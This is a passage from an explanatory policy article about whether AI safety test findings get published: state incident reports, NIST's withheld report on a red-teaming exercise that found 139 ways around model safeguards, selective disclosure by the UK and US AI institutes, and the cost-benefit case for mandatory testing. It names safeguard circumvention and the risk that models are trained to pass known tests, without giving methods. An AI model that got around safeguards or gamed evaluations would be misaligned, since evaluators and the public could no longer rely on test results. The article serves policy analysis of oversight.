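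State authorities must also publish yearly reports on safety incidents, starting with California's Office of Emergency Services in 2027, followed by New York's office in 2028 and Illinois's emergency agency in 2029. But the incident data will be anonymised and aggregated, so a business choosing between two models won't learn which company had the incidents.

### Governments withhold findings too

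When only a government has a finding, its officials decide whether to publish it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get around the safeguards of several AI systems, and found 139 new ways to do it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The systems included Meta's Llama and products from three smaller companies, and company representatives were present.

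NIST never published the finished report. In August 2025, WIRED reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises the account. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies even under President Biden. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment.

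The political explanation is plausible but rests largely on anonymous sources, who didn't all agree on the details. One participant suspected hostility to diversity-related work. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction.

The risk of misuse could have justified withholding the 139 methods, at least until the companies had fixed their systems, but it can't explain why NIST withheld the whole report. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Publishing that finding could have helped companies trying to follow the guidance, with little benefit to attackers. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan called for revisions to the guidance and more tests of this kind, so the report would have been relevant to the administration's own policy.

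The British and American governments also have institutes that test advanced models, and neither has promised to publish everything it finds. In 2024 the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. When it published its first results that May, it identified the five models only by colours. The American institute, which is part of NIST, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In the announcement, it said it planned to give the companies feedback but did not commit to publishing the results.

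Secrecy about methods is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. Selecting which results to publish is harder to defend if the institute doesn't say how it selects them. Both institutes rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, so they face much the same pressure as private evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies. Charnock and colleagues, citing the companies, describe how government testers found weaknesses in unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. The tests were evidently useful, but an outsider can't tell from a company's account how many weaknesses remained.

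An institute could at least publish a list of the models it has tested, stating whether it has published each model's results and who decided. The list would reveal no attack methods, but readers could see whether the unpublished tests were mostly of models from companies whose cooperation the institute needed.

### Would companies stop looking for problems?

A company can't be forced to disclose a result it doesn't have, so a duty to publish might discourage testing. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, and finding the fault early saves the company $5 million in later repairs and compensation. The test is worth $500,000 on average, so the company runs it. If a law requires the company to publish the fault, and publication would cost it $4 million in lost sales, finding the fault saves only $1 million. The test is then worth $100,000 on average, and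 the company no longer has a financial reason to run it. If it skips the test, any fault goes undisclosed and unrepaired.

Meta's lawyers reportedly reasoned similarly about research on children. The objection is strongest when a fault would embarrass the company but mostly harm other people, because the company then gains little by finding it.

The usual reply is that the law can require the test as well as the disclosure. In the example, the test would now cost the company $100,000 more than it is worth. If the fine for skipping it were $1 million, the company would do better to run the test if the chance of having to pay was above 10%. Drug companies face a much stronger version of this rule, since they can't sell a new drug in the United States without trials.

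SB 53 makes only part of this reply possible. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, for example by skipping a test it promised. But the company writes the framework, so it can promise fewer tests from the start, or remove one later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois auditor can check that the company ran the tests it promised but cannot require more. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

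Like the transparency index's checklist, a list of required tests will miss faults that its writers didn't think of. A law could also require companies to say, for each danger on an official list, whether they tested for it and, if not, why. A company that skipped a test to avoid bad results would then have to disclose that it hadn't tested for that danger.

Lawmakers could reduce how much a company loses when it finds a fault that isn't on any list. Suppose a company that reports an unexpected fault to the regulator gets 90 days to repair it before publication, and this cuts its lost sales from $4 million to $1 million. The test is then worth $400,000 on average, twice what it costs, so the company would run it even without the threat of a fine. Customers would be using a faulty model in the meantime, so the regulator would need the power to shorten the delay if the fault could seriously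 hurt them.
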